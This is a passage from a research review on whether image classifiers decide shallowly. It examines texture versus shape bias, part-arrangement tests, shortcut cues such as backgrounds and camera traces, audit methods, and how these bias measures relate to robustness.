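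The best-known test of this kind is the cue-conflict test, from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019). It uses style transfer, which repaints one image in the texture of another, to make pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. People chose the shape about 95% of the time, while standard networks such as ResNet50 typically chose the texture in 70% to 80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025).

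Also in 2019, Brendel and Bethge published BagNets, which can't use the long-range arrangement of parts. A BagNet is a modified ResNet that scores small squares of the image separately and averages the scores, so a square's position doesn't affect the result. According to Doshi and colleagues, BagNets were 41% accurate on ImageNet with squares 9 pixels wide, 55% with 17 pixels and 61% with 33 pixels. An ordinary vision transformer in the same comparison was 76% accurate.

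These scores show that a network can classify much of ImageNet without using how parts more than 33 pixels apart are arranged. High accuracy on ImageNet is therefore poor evidence that a network uses arrangement. But BagNets show only that a network can do without it, and an ordinary ResNet50 might reach its answers quite differently.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, identify three flaws in the cue-conflict test:

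- The "texture" in the images wasn't only texture. It also carried colour and pieces of outline, for example in an image that combined the shape of a boat with the texture of a chair.
- The texture covered the background as well as the object. Convolutional networks add up local evidence from the whole image, so the texture had more area in which to count.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the silhouettes of the categories, which may have nudged them towards shape.

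Doshi and colleagues provide separate evidence for the second flaw. When they removed the texture from the background but left it on the object, preference for shape rose substantially across 86 networks, although the networks hadn't changed.

The test also measures which cue a network prefers when two cues conflict, which can differ from how much the network needs either one. Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. They used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories. To remove global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles, which leaves large parts intact. To remove local shape too, they used a 6 by 6 grid, which breaks up those parts into tiles about 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the images to grey. Twenty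 people saw the images for a fifth of a second each and chose from a list of written names.

The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that people and networks kept:

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, older training recipe | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
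| ResNet50, modern training recipe | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

These results count against the claim that convolutional networks decide mainly by texture, which is one version of the second sense of "shallow". Even the older ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture. The results give some support to the claim that networks are shallow in the third sense, since the same network kept 83% of its accuracy when the large parts of the object were in the wrong places.

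But people kept 96.5% under the same shuffle, even though they can see how a dog's parts fit together. A single tile may contain the dog's whole head, which is enough to tell a dog from an aeroplane. The coarse shuffle shows that neither networks nor people need the global arrangement to recognize these 16 categories, but it can't show whether they use the arrangement when it is there.

The finer shuffle is more informative. A network working like a BagNet with 33-pixel squares should still classify images shuffled in 37-pixel tiles fairly well, because it would lose only the squares that are cut. But the older ResNet50 fell to 28%. It apparently depends a lot on how small pieces join into a part, and much less on how parts join into an object.

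The size of the fall is less certain, because the smoothing filter was gentler than the shuffle and shuffling adds artificial borders between tiles. With almost the same settings, the filter left about half of the texture by the researchers' own measure, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape, so 80% and 28% aren't quite comparable. To test the effect of the borders, Burgert and colleagues ran a control experiment with an 8 by 8 grid. The older ResNet50 scored 54% when they drew only the borders on the intact photograph and 7% when they shuffled the tiles. The borders alone lowered the score a lot, but shuffling lowered it much further.

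The scoring rule was also stricter for networks than for people, because a network's answer counted only if the network gave it a probability above 50%. When the researchers accepted the network's top answer instead, the older ResNet50 scored 36% without local shape and ConvNeXtV2 scored 75%, about the same as people.

The two ResNet50s have the same architecture, so the gap between 28% and 62% comes from training. Part of it may come from exposure to damaged images, since the modern recipe blanks out rectangles and pastes in pieces of other photographs. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such similarities between training and test images could affect their results. Modern training also doesn't always help. For example, an EfficientNet, another convolutional network with a recent training recipe, kept only 24%.

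Reliance on shape varied with the subject as well. A ResNet50 relied more on local shape than on texture for 88% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The exceptions included zebras, spider's webs and stone walls, for which it relied unusually little on local shape. This makes sense because their surfaces are so distinctive. ResNet50s trained on satellite images depended most on texture. Those trained on medical images tended to depend on colour, except those trained on chest X-rays, which have no colour. A finding about photographs of dogs is therefore weak evidence of what a network uses in a tissue sample.

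### Measuring joint use

Shuffling disturbs every part at once, so it doesn't show which parts a network combines. A measure called the AND-interaction does. For a set of parts *S*, it is

I(S) = Σ over subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) × v(T)

Here *v(T)* is the network's output when only the parts in *T* are visible and a mask covers the others, and |S| is the number of parts in *S*. Suppose a network's score for "bicycle" is 0 when it sees neither the wheel nor the frame, 1 when it sees the wheel alone, 1 when it sees the frame alone and 5 when it sees both. The interaction is

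I(wheel, frame) = 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3

The two parts together contribute 3 more than the sum of their separate contributions. If the network only added up evidence, the two parts together would give 2 and the interaction would be 0. If either part were enough for the full score of 1, the two together would also give 1 and the interaction would be −1. For larger sets, the alternating signs subtract everything that smaller combinations already account for. The interactions of all the sets therefore add up to the network's output, in this case 1 + 1 + 3 = 5.

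An input divided into ten parts has 1,024 possible sets of parts, and a network could in principle use all of them. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* found that only about 20 to 80 sets per input had an effect larger than 5% of the strongest set's effect. The tasks were small, such as recognising handwritten threes, spotting glasses on a face and classifying 3D models of objects. For 3D models of motorbikes, the combination of light, front wheel and middle frame raised the score in all five examples shown, while the combination of handle, front wheel and front frame usually lowered it.

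The same combinations recurred across inputs and networks. For one category in each task, a list of 30 to 100 combinations covered more than 60% to 80% of the strong ones in a typical input. Between 50% and 95% of the strong combinations in one network also appeared in a second network trained on the same task, compared with under 5% for combinations chosen at random. So the interactions are probably a real part of how networks solve these tasks, and they are good evidence that the networks do more than add up separate parts. It is less clear whether such a short list would cover as much in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes.

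Researchers have also measured how the interaction between two image patches depends on the number of other patches visible (the interaction's *order*). *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021) reports that interactions are usually strong when very few or nearly all of the other patches are visible, and weak in between. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same pattern across different architectures and types of data. The networks therefore seem to combine patches in small local groups and across the whole image more than in medium-sized groups. If an object's main parts form a medium-sized group, this would fit with the ResNet50 that needed local shape much more than global shape. That link is speculative, because what counts as medium-sized depends on how finely the researchers divide the image.

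An AND-interaction doesn't show that arrangement matters, though. A network that checked for a wheel and a frame anywhere in the image would also have an interaction of 3, even if the wheel were above the saddle.

### Concepts built from other concepts

Some researchers look inside the network for complex concepts built from simpler ones. The curve detectors found in a vision transformer are a small-scale example. A curve consists of short edges, each at a slightly different angle from the last. The same edges in other positions would make a zigzag, so a detector that responds only to curves has to be sensitive to where the edges are.

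*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) maps such connections through a whole network. It finds concepts much as ACE does, by grouping image segments, but separately at each layer. It then tests whether an earlier concept contributes to a later one by computing a TCAV score with the later concept in place of the class.

In a VGG16, the map for "tow truck" shows separate concepts for wheels and asphalt feeding into a concept for a wheel on a road. In another convolutional network, concepts for bird parts, tree branches and background feed into concepts for jays, and the last mapped layer separates blue jays from other jays. The number of concepts for a class peaked at about 20, a little over a third of the way through the network, and fell to about two in the final layer, usually one for the object and one for its surroundings.

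Kowal and colleagues also used the maps to trace how a ResNet50 misclassified a tricycle as a rickshaw. The wheels and handlebars matched the network's tricycle concepts, but from the second mapped layer onwards, the folding hood matched its rickshaw concepts. The mistake was about a part rather than the arrangement of parts, and it was small, since many rickshaws are tricycles with a hood.

In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) identified connections between concepts and also cut them. They trained a three-layer network to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, with labels for 21 concepts such as "vertical stroke", "cornered shape" and "digit 7". They counted two concepts in successive layers as linked if the network's attention to them rose and fell together across images. For sevens, the links ran from strokes and curves to a cornered shape, and from there to the digit.

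Mu and colleagues removed the linked connections, and by the time they had removed nearly 30% of all connections, accuracy had fallen from 99.6% to about 50%, no better than guessing. When they removed nearly 95% of the unlinked connections instead, accuracy was still about 60%. On a second task, separating carnivores from herbivores, removing linked connections didn't cause the steepest fall, but it eventually lowered accuracy to about 40%, worse than guessing.

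These experiments are decent evidence that networks build concepts in stages, though Mu and colleagues tested only three- and five-layer networks they had trained with concept labels. Neither method tests spatial arrangement. Kowal and colleagues average the activations over all positions in a segment before grouping segments into concepts, so their "wheel on a road" might be any image region that contains a wheel and some asphalt, and a bag-of-parts network could produce a similar map.

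### The same pieces in a different order

Doshi and colleagues made pairs of images that a network can't classify without using the arrangement of their parts. Both images in a pair consist of the same 16 square pieces, which form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. The researchers used an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, they combined its prediction for the wolf with its prediction for the rearranged elephant, until a single set of pieces formed both animals.

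The test had 72 pairs of images, and a network scored on a pair only if it classified both images correctly. A network that ignored the order of the pieces would give the same answer for both images and so always fail. Guessing at random among the nine animals in the test would succeed on 1 pair in 81, or about 1.2%.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP vision transformer, trained on images with text | 75% | 78% |
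| DINOv2 vision transformer, trained without labels | 84% | 61% |
| Vision transformer trained on labelled images | 76% | 24% |
| BagNet with 33-pixel squares | 61% | 6% |

The best networks scored close to people, who saw each image for three quarters of a second, so these networks are not "shallow" in the third sense. Accuracy on ordinary photographs gives little indication of which networks will do this well. The SigLIP transformer and the one trained on labels have the same basic design and almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but SigLIP solved more than three times as many pairs.

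ResNet50 solved 12 of the 72 pairs (17%). That is low, but a network that ignored arrangement completely should have solved none. A network might solve some pairs without using the overall arrangement, by recognising an animal from the few pixels at the seams between pieces. But the BagNet's squares also cross those seams, and it solved only four pairs, so seams probably don't account for all of ResNet50's successes.

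Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones, because the images look like paintings and a network fails a pair if the style confuses it about either animal. To get around this, Doshi and colleagues compared the networks' activations for different images. In the later layers of EVA-CLIP, another high-scoring transformer trained with text, two wolves made from different pieces produced more similar activations than a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces. In ResNet50, images made from the same pieces produced more similar activations through the last layer. This supports the view that ResNet50 mostly represents the pieces and only slightly represents the animal they form.

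They also tested how DINOv2 combines the pieces through attention, the mechanism by which patches in a transformer exchange information. When they limited each patch in a middle layer to exchanging information with patches at most two steps away, DINOv2's score on the pairs fell sharply. When they blocked those neighbours and allowed only more distant patches, the score hardly changed. Limiting attention to nearby patches had less effect on the transformer trained on labels, whose score was already lower.

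Methods that make networks prefer shape in the cue-conflict test mostly did not improve these scores. Training on repainted images, for instance, raised the preference for shape but had little or no effect on the number of pairs solved. A network can prefer shape more because it uses texture less, without getting better at fitting parts together. Across the 86 networks, the two measures correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

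DINOv2's concepts are consistent with its success on the pairs. *Into the Rabbit Hull* found three concepts that were active across the entire dataset and indicated whether a patch was at the left, right or bottom of the image. Others were active along the edges of objects, including all 50 of the concepts most important for tracing an object's outline. The concept that marks everything except the animal also depends on a relation between two places in the image.

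However, most of DINOv2's concepts weren't tied to a position, and a network can hold information about position without using it for classification. The anagram pairs show that DINOv2 does use it. The two images in each pair differed only in where the pieces were, and DINOv2 identified both animals in 44 of the 72 pairs.

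## Reliance on concepts that only accompany the object

A network could combine the parts of a ship perfectly and still classify an image as a ship mainly because of the water around it. Such a network is shallow in the fourth sense because it relies on a concept that is irrelevant to the category. Testing for this requires an exact definition of a shortcut, and the definition has some awkward cases.

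### Defining a shortcut

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts. People decide which features of an image are relevant to the task, and a correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious, even if it is perfect. A shortcut exists only when a network bases its decisions on a spurious correlation, so a dataset can contain spurious correlations that a particular network doesn't use.

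Some spurious correlations exist in the world. For example, waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do. Other spurious correlations come from how people collect images. If all the waterbird pictures came from a photographer who signs every picture, the signature would be correlated with waterbirds. Adding pictures by other photographers would weaken that correlation but not the one between waterbirds and water.

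Experiments can measure whether a network uses a cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, start with images that lack the cue and that the network doesn't assign to class *j*. They add the cue and count how often the answer changes to *j*:

score = P(answer is j with the cue | answer was not j without it)

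In this test, a network counts as relying on the cue if the score is above 0.85, and as not relying on it if the score is below 0.1. To test whether a network relies on water to recognize ships, one would edit water into photographs of trucks and count how often the network answers "ship".

A low score doesn't rule out every kind of reliance, though. A network might require both a hull and water to classify an image as a ship. It wouldn't label a truck in a flood as a ship, but it would miss a ship in dry dock. To find that weakness, researchers have to remove the cue as well as add it.

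### Whether water is irrelevant to ships

Researchers use different standards to decide which features are relevant. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and identified four standards, sometimes several in the same paper. Only 12 papers used the usual statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious if it isn't causal. The four standards give different verdicts on water as a cue for "ship":

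| Standard for an acceptable cue | Papers using it | Verdict on water |
|---|---|---|
| It is relevant to the task | 104 | Fails, because a ship in dry dock is still a ship |
| It holds for new data | 126 | Passes at sea, fails in a shipyard |
| A person would use it | 53 | Passes as a hint, fails as the main evidence |
| It does no harm | 80 | Depends on what the network is for |

If "ship" names an object, water is irrelevant to the category but can still be good evidence for it. Suppose ships and trucks are equally common, and water appears in 95% of ship photographs and 5% of truck photographs. The absence of water then shifts the odds towards "truck" by a factor of 19. If a clear view of the hull favours "ship" by 1,000 to 1, a sensible classifier still answers "ship" for a vessel in dry dock, at about 53 to 1. If fog reduces the evidence from the hull to 10 to 1, the same classifier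 answers "truck", at about 2 to 1, a mistake a person might well make too.

Using the water is therefore a defect only when the network gives it more weight than its reliability as a cue justifies. Hermann and colleagues measured this excess against an ideal classifier. The right weight also depends on where people will use the network, because the 95% figure would be badly wrong in a shipyard.

### Human faces and the tench

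The tench is a freshwater fish with its own class in ImageNet, and anglers often hold it up for the camera. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that learns a concept from a few image segments that a user labels. The researchers used it to define concepts such as "human face", "fish" and "sky", then computed TCAV scores for a ResNet-101. Faces were highly relevant to "tench". Earlier researchers had found a similar result in InceptionV1, which has a different architecture, so Zhao and colleagues suspect that the training images are the cause.

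TCAV does not measure the size of an effect, so adding a face to photographs of other things, or cropping out the angler, would give stronger evidence. Still, the same association appears in two architectures, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one network.

A face is not part of a fish, but whether it counts as relevant in a photograph of one still depends on the list of labels. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of a person displaying a tench. ImageNet has a class for "scuba diver" but none for "angler" or "person", so the only correct answer is "tench" and only the fish counts as relevant. If the list included "angler", that answer would also be correct, and the face would be relevant to it.

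### Cues that people can't see

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, studied cues that, unlike the faces, are often invisible, such as the traces left by a particular camera or by JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail. They tested 47 encoders. For encoders trained to match images with text, such as CLIP, linear probes identified which of six compression levels an image had with over 80% accuracy. Even with 95% of each photograph masked to hide its content, probes on all of these encoders identified the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing.

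To test whether the traces affect the results, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, an encoder had to find the matching photograph of the same subject among many others. An encoder with a nearly perfect score could fall below 85% when the non-matching photographs came from the same type of camera as the given one, because it sometimes ranked a photograph from that type of camera above the one of the same subject.

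*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that encoders learn these traces because the traces correlate with the labels. The paper measures this correlation with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The correlation between JPEG settings and classes was low, at 0.047 in the 1,000-class version of ImageNet and 0.067 in the larger version with about 21,000 classes. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to the traces in all four architecture families tested, but the two datasets differ in many other ways.

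They therefore strengthened the correlation step by step. They defined 22 JPEG settings and assigned one at random to each of the 1,000 classes. Each training image received its class's setting with probability *p* and a random setting otherwise, and they trained a separate ResNet50 for each value of *p*. About 45 classes shared each setting, so the compression could narrow down an image's class but never determine it.

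On test images with their original compression, weak correlations did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but stronger ones caused increasingly large losses. On test images compressed by the same rule as the training images, accuracy rose with the correlation. This contrast is strong evidence of a shortcut, because the two sets of test images showed the same objects and differed only in their compression. The networks also became better at encoding resizing, camera make and aperture, although the researchers had linked only compression to the classes. The networks seem to have learned to use fine pixel-level traces in general.

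The experiment is less informative about ordinary ImageNet. At *p* = 0, probes could barely identify the compression, and they did worse than probes on a network trained on the original images. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the original images contain usable correlations, but random compression within each class also trains a network to ignore compression, which could produce the same difference. In another experiment, networks trained on AI-generated images that all had the same compression were still about as sensitive to compression as networks trained on ordinary ImageNet. The researchers suggest that image generators reproduce traces from the photographs they were trained on.

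The effect was also modest under ordinary training. Stojnić and colleagues tested a ResNet50 trained on unaltered ImageNet in two extreme arrangements. In one, only images of the correct class shared the test image's compression, and in the other, only images of the wrong classes did. Accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points between the two, or by 4.2 points when they varied resizing instead.

LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, has no classes, so the researchers sorted the captions of images with camera data into 6,238 topics. Photographs of football tended to have longer focal lengths than those of plots of land, and photographs of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time. The researchers trained CLIP-style networks on three sets of 6.4 million images, in which the association between topics and camera settings was 0.166, 0.255 or 0.396. Training on the set with the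 strongest association led to the most interference from camera type and the lowest accuracy at recognising objects. Selecting images to vary the association also changes the mix of topics somewhat, so the loss of accuracy is harder to interpret than the loss on ImageNet.

Among current encoders, CLIP, SigLIP and similar models are the most sensitive, followed by some label-trained ConvNeXts. The DINO family is among the least sensitive, though not immune. One reason may be that these networks train without labels or captions that could reward using the traces. Another is that their training images are heavily blurred and altered in colour. Stojnić and colleagues roughly halved the 2.7-point gap when they applied these changes to a ResNet50.

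The same low-level traces can be the right evidence for a different label. Networks more sensitive to them were noticeably better at telling AI-generated images from photographs.

### Shortcuts nobody thought to look for

A vocabulary of human concepts would miss compression traces, because word lists like those of Canizales and colleagues consist of things people can describe. ACE and CRAFT don't start from words, but a person still has to name the concepts they find, and slight compression is invisible to that person. A visible concept may then get the credit. If photographs of football share a long focal length, an analysis using a list that includes "stadium" but no camera settings could attribute evidence from the lens to the stadium.

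Adebayo and colleagues tested how well explanations expose a network's reliance on a cue that the auditor doesn't suspect. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to one class of images in sets of hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs, then compared networks that relied on the cue with networks that didn't. TCAV exposed the reliance when the list of concepts included the tag or the stripes, but when the list contained only ordinary concepts, a statistical test couldn't distinguish the two kinds of network. TCAV was poor at detecting reliance on the blur even when the blur was on the list. Heatmaps highlighted the tag even in networks that didn't rely on it.

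Failing to find a difference between two short lists of scores is weak evidence that none exists. The user study provides more direct evidence. Two hundred people rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Those who saw only the predictions gave the defective networks a median of 4. With TCAV, the median was 2 among people who had heard about the possible cues in advance and 3 among those who hadn't. The uninformed TCAV users gave the sound networks a median of 4, so the explanations had some effect, but a 3 probably wouldn't stop a hospital or company from using a defective network.

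*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a measure that compares all kinds of explanation on the same scale when the cue is unknown, and argues that some of them may be effective. This test differs from the user study, in which people had to notice the problem for themselves.

### Testing many candidates together

Auditors can reduce the number of unsuspected cues by testing a long list of candidates, including some from written records. But testing them one at a time produces false alarms. Suppose a layer's activations vary only with a patient's sex, and income has a correlation of 0.6 with sex. Income tested alone accounts for 36% of the variation (0.6 squared), but it accounts for no additional variation once sex is included in the analysis.

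Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, analyse all the candidates together. Their method divides the variation in a layer's activations into shares:

concepts' shares + label's share + unexplained share = 1

It first uses partial least squares to find combinations of concepts that vary together with combinations of activations. When concepts overlap, it assigns their shared variation to the concept with the largest weight.

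They tested this on skin-cancer classifiers by inserting a microscope lens into photographs. One network was trained without the lens, so it couldn't have learned to rely on it. As the researchers strengthened the correlation between the lens and melanoma in the audit images, a linear probe gave the lens up to 12% of the total importance, while ICON gave it less than 1% in the last two layers. In networks trained with the lens in a growing share of the melanoma images, ICON's score for the lens at the output rose from about 0 to 43%, so its low score for the first network wasn't due to an inability to detect reliance on the lens.

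They also examined a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60% accuracy. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. When they retrained the network on people among whom sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53%, barely better than guessing. This drop supports ICON's result, although ICON could miss a weaker cue that overlaps with sex because it assigns shared variation to the strongest concept.

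ICON can't detect a concept that isn't on its list, but it does measure how much of the variation in a network's output the listed concepts leave unexplained. For a network that estimated age from brain scans, actual age accounted for about 77% of the variation, and about 22% remained unexplained. The unexplained part could come from an unsuspected shortcut or from listed concepts that affect the output in a non-linear way, and ICON can't distinguish the two. The largest contributor after age was the date of the scan, at 0.4%. A person couldn't read that date from the image, so an audit can cover cues that people can't see, as long as someone has recorded them.

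Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, look instead for the regions where shortcuts lie, which can vary from image to image. They compare heatmaps from three networks: the one under audit, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict a suspected attribute, such as a person's sex. If *u*, *w* and *v* are the three heatmaps in that order, with the regions ranked by importance, then

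shortcut alignment = corr(u − û, v − v̂)

where *û* and *v̂* are the parts of *u* and *v* that a linear fit on *w* predicts. A high value means that the audited network and the attribute network highlight the same regions for reasons that the balanced network doesn't share. Non-negative factorisation then sorts the images into overlapping groups with similar regions.

For a network that classified hair colour, the evidence for the task was mostly in the hair, and the shortcut regions were lower down, around clothing and background. Of the ten most typical images in one group, nine showed men and eight showed blond people, and the network got nine of the ten wrong. Blond men had been rare in its training data. Across five datasets, the 20% of images ranked riskiest using the groups contained far more than 20% of the errors.

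The maps are less convincing as evidence of what the networks used, because masking the shortcut regions had small and inconsistent effects, whereas masking the task regions usually lowered accuracy. The method also requires someone to suspect the attribute in advance, and it is poorly suited to a compression trace that covers the entire image.

### Whether the network or the data is at fault

The tench result and the brain-scan networks' reliance on sex each appeared in two architectures, which suggests that both come from the data. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the data directly by laying textures over CIFAR-10 photographs, with a different texture for each of the ten classes. They varied the probability that, early in training, the texture matched the object's class.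 At 10%, the texture carries no information about the class, while at 75% it carries about 1.7 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the class.

Park and colleagues then showed the networks images with the texture of a different class. After early training at 10%, the networks named the object in 30.5% of these images and the texture's class in 6.8%. After early training at 75%, the figures were 8.8% and 74.7%. Next, they trained all the networks further on images whose texture always matched the object. After one pass through these images, the networks that started at 10% named the object in 4.7% of the mismatched images, down from 30.5%. After 48 passes, every network named the texture's class every time.

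A good start therefore delayed the shortcut but didn't prevent it. A good encoder doesn't guarantee protection either. Park and colleagues trained simple classifiers on fixed image features, including those of DINOv2 and a version of CLIP. The classifiers averaged 56.9% accuracy on the conflicting images when the texture was uninformative during training and 11.4% when it always matched.

When the texture always matches the object, nothing in the training images indicates that the object is the intended answer, so it seems unfair to count reliance on texture as the network's error. But the network's design does affect how readily it relies on texture. After training on handwritten digits whose texture always matched, a small convolutional network recognised 3.2% of digits with conflicting textures, and a small attention-based network recognised 48.0%. In Hermann and colleagues' experiments,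 the training data did show which cue was more reliable, so the excess reliance on the easier cue was a flaw in the network.

### Independence from the other three senses

A concept can be irrelevant whether it is simple or complex. Probes could detect the compression traces after only two of a ResNet50's five blocks, so these traces are simple by the measure of feature complexity. A human face is complex because its parts have a definite arrangement, but it is just as irrelevant to identifying a fish. Simplicity bias probably makes reliance on simple irrelevant cues more common.

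The number of concepts behind a decision doesn't show whether they are relevant either. The networks that learned to use compression also became sensitive to several other traces, so they could base a decision on many irrelevant cues at once, whereas the birdwatcher uses a single relevant one, the wing bar.

An encoder that uses the arrangement of parts can still be affected by the type of camera that took the photograph. In Doshi and colleagues' test with rearranged pieces, a SigLIP encoder did better than DINOv2. Ramos and colleagues used encoders to find the ten images most similar to each photograph. On average, 59% of those images came from the same type of camera as the photograph with a SigLIP encoder, and 54% with DINOv2. SigLIP was thus better at fitting parts together but also more affected by the camera, though the two studies may have used different versions of the encoders.

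## Whether shallow decisions cause failures

Premise 4 is that shallow reasoning fails when conditions change or when someone attacks the network. Even if a network uses water to recognise ships, its error rate on ships also depends on what else it uses and which images it is given.

### Three kinds of failure

Reliance on irrelevant concepts should cause failures under distribution shift, because those concepts can stop appearing with the label. For example, a network that relies on water to recognize ships may miss a ship in dry dock. It is less clear whether reliance on simple concepts should cause failures. Blur can remove a texture, but in the ResNet50 that Fel, Béthune and colleagues studied, noise disturbed complex concepts more than simple ones.

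A network can fail on rare cases even when the images it sees in use are like those it was trained on. If 5% of cows stand on beaches, both in training and in use, a network that relies on grass can miss many of them and still have high average accuracy. Researchers therefore divide the test images into groups by label and cue, such as "cow on grass" and "cow on sand", and report the accuracy on the worst group. Relying on irrelevant concepts should also cause these failures. So should relying on few concepts, if an unusual specimen lacks the one mark that the network needs and the network has no other evidence to use.

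In a deliberate attack, someone searches for images that the network gets wrong, so the network isn't protected by such images being rare. The attacker may alter pixels or add a real object to the scene. A network that has little backup evidence for its decisions should be easier to fool because the attacker has less to change. If the network also ignores how the parts of an image are arranged, an added object can affect the decision wherever it is placed.

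### Bias measures across many networks

Much of the evidence is correlational. Researchers score many networks for a bias and check whether the score predicts robustness. The usual score comes from the cue-conflict test, with its cats in elephant skin:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

A low score suggests reliance on texture, so it bears mainly on the "simple" sense of shallow.

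*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet50s that differed only in how they were trained. Networks with more shape bias were less accurate on ordinary photographs. Among networks without adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the network), shape bias correlated moderately with accuracy on sketches, cartoons and other renditions, but not with robustness to attacks or to corruptions such as noise. Adversarially trained networks did best on renditions and attacks when their shape bias was about 0.5.

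Gavrikov and Keuper also filtered out everything except fine detail, which left images that people could hardly recognise. Networks that could still classify some of these images (9% at best) tended to do better on every kind of test except adversarial attacks, where they did worse. Using fine detail can apparently help against one kind of failure and hurt against another.

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) reported more favourable results for shape bias in *Beyond Accuracy*. Across 326 networks, shape bias correlated positively with accuracy, robustness to attacks and robustness to unfamiliar image styles. But the networks differed in architecture and training data as well as training method, and any of these could raise both shape bias and the measure it correlated with. The correlation with robustness to unfamiliar styles is also partly a result of the test images. At least three of the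 five test sets for unfamiliar styles replace or remove texture, so a network that needs texture is bound to do badly on them.

Hesse and colleagues' comparisons between matched groups of networks are more informative. The robustness columns give the share of ordinary accuracy that the networks kept:

| Change from standard training | Shape bias | Under attack | Under corruption | In unfamiliar styles |
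|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.29 → 0.72 | 12% → 52% | 66% → 62% | 60% → 63% |
| A modern recipe with 600 epochs | 0.25 → 0.27 | 12% → 47% | 50% → 6% | 52% → 31% |
| Training on images with text | 0.35 → 0.56 | 18% → 10% | 62% → 60% | 56% → 100% |

The modern recipe made networks nearly four times as robust to attack with almost no change in shape bias. Training with text raised shape bias a lot, but robustness to attack fell. Shape bias, as measured by the cue-conflict score, therefore doesn't reliably track robustness to attack.

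Hesse and colleagues also measured object focus, which is how much accuracy a network keeps when the background comes from a different class. This measure is closer to the "irrelevant" sense of "shallow", and it correlated strongly with all three kinds of robustness. The correlation gives some support to premise 4, although it may only reflect that better networks do better on every measure. Object focus stayed at 0.92 under the modern recipe while robustness to corruption collapsed, so a network can score well on it and still have a severe weakness.

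The cue-conflict test itself may be part of the problem. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that many of the differences in test scores between training strategies are not statistically significant, and that the trends are inconsistent. Noise in a measure weakens its correlation with everything else, so Gavrikov and Keuper's results are good evidence against using this score to predict failures, but weaker evidence that shape itself doesn't matter.

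### Repainted photographs and line drawings

Experiments that change how networks are trained provide stronger evidence than comparisons of finished networks. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues trained networks on photographs repainted in the style of paintings. This increased the networks' shape bias and their robustness to image corruption, and the researchers attributed the greater robustness to the shape bias.

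Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two. They trained ResNet18s on 20 ImageNet classes, adding different kinds of altered images. Some were line drawings, which keep an object's outline and remove its texture. All the networks were about 87% accurate on ordinary photographs.

| Added training images | Shape answers on 100 cue-conflict images | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
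|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| Line drawings | 46 | 62.0% |
| Repainted line drawings | 55 | 71.8% |
| Line drawings, then repainted photographs | 62 | 71.6% |
| Repainted line drawings blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0% |

Training on line drawings quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted photographs. Of the networks trained on altered images, the most robust had the least shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes networks robust and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) similarly warns against assuming that shape bias is the cause when training on altered images improves robustness.

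On the other side, *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that starting training with shape raised both shape bias and average accuracy across 17 sets of unfamiliar images. But raising both together can't show that one caused the other, which is why the line drawings matter.

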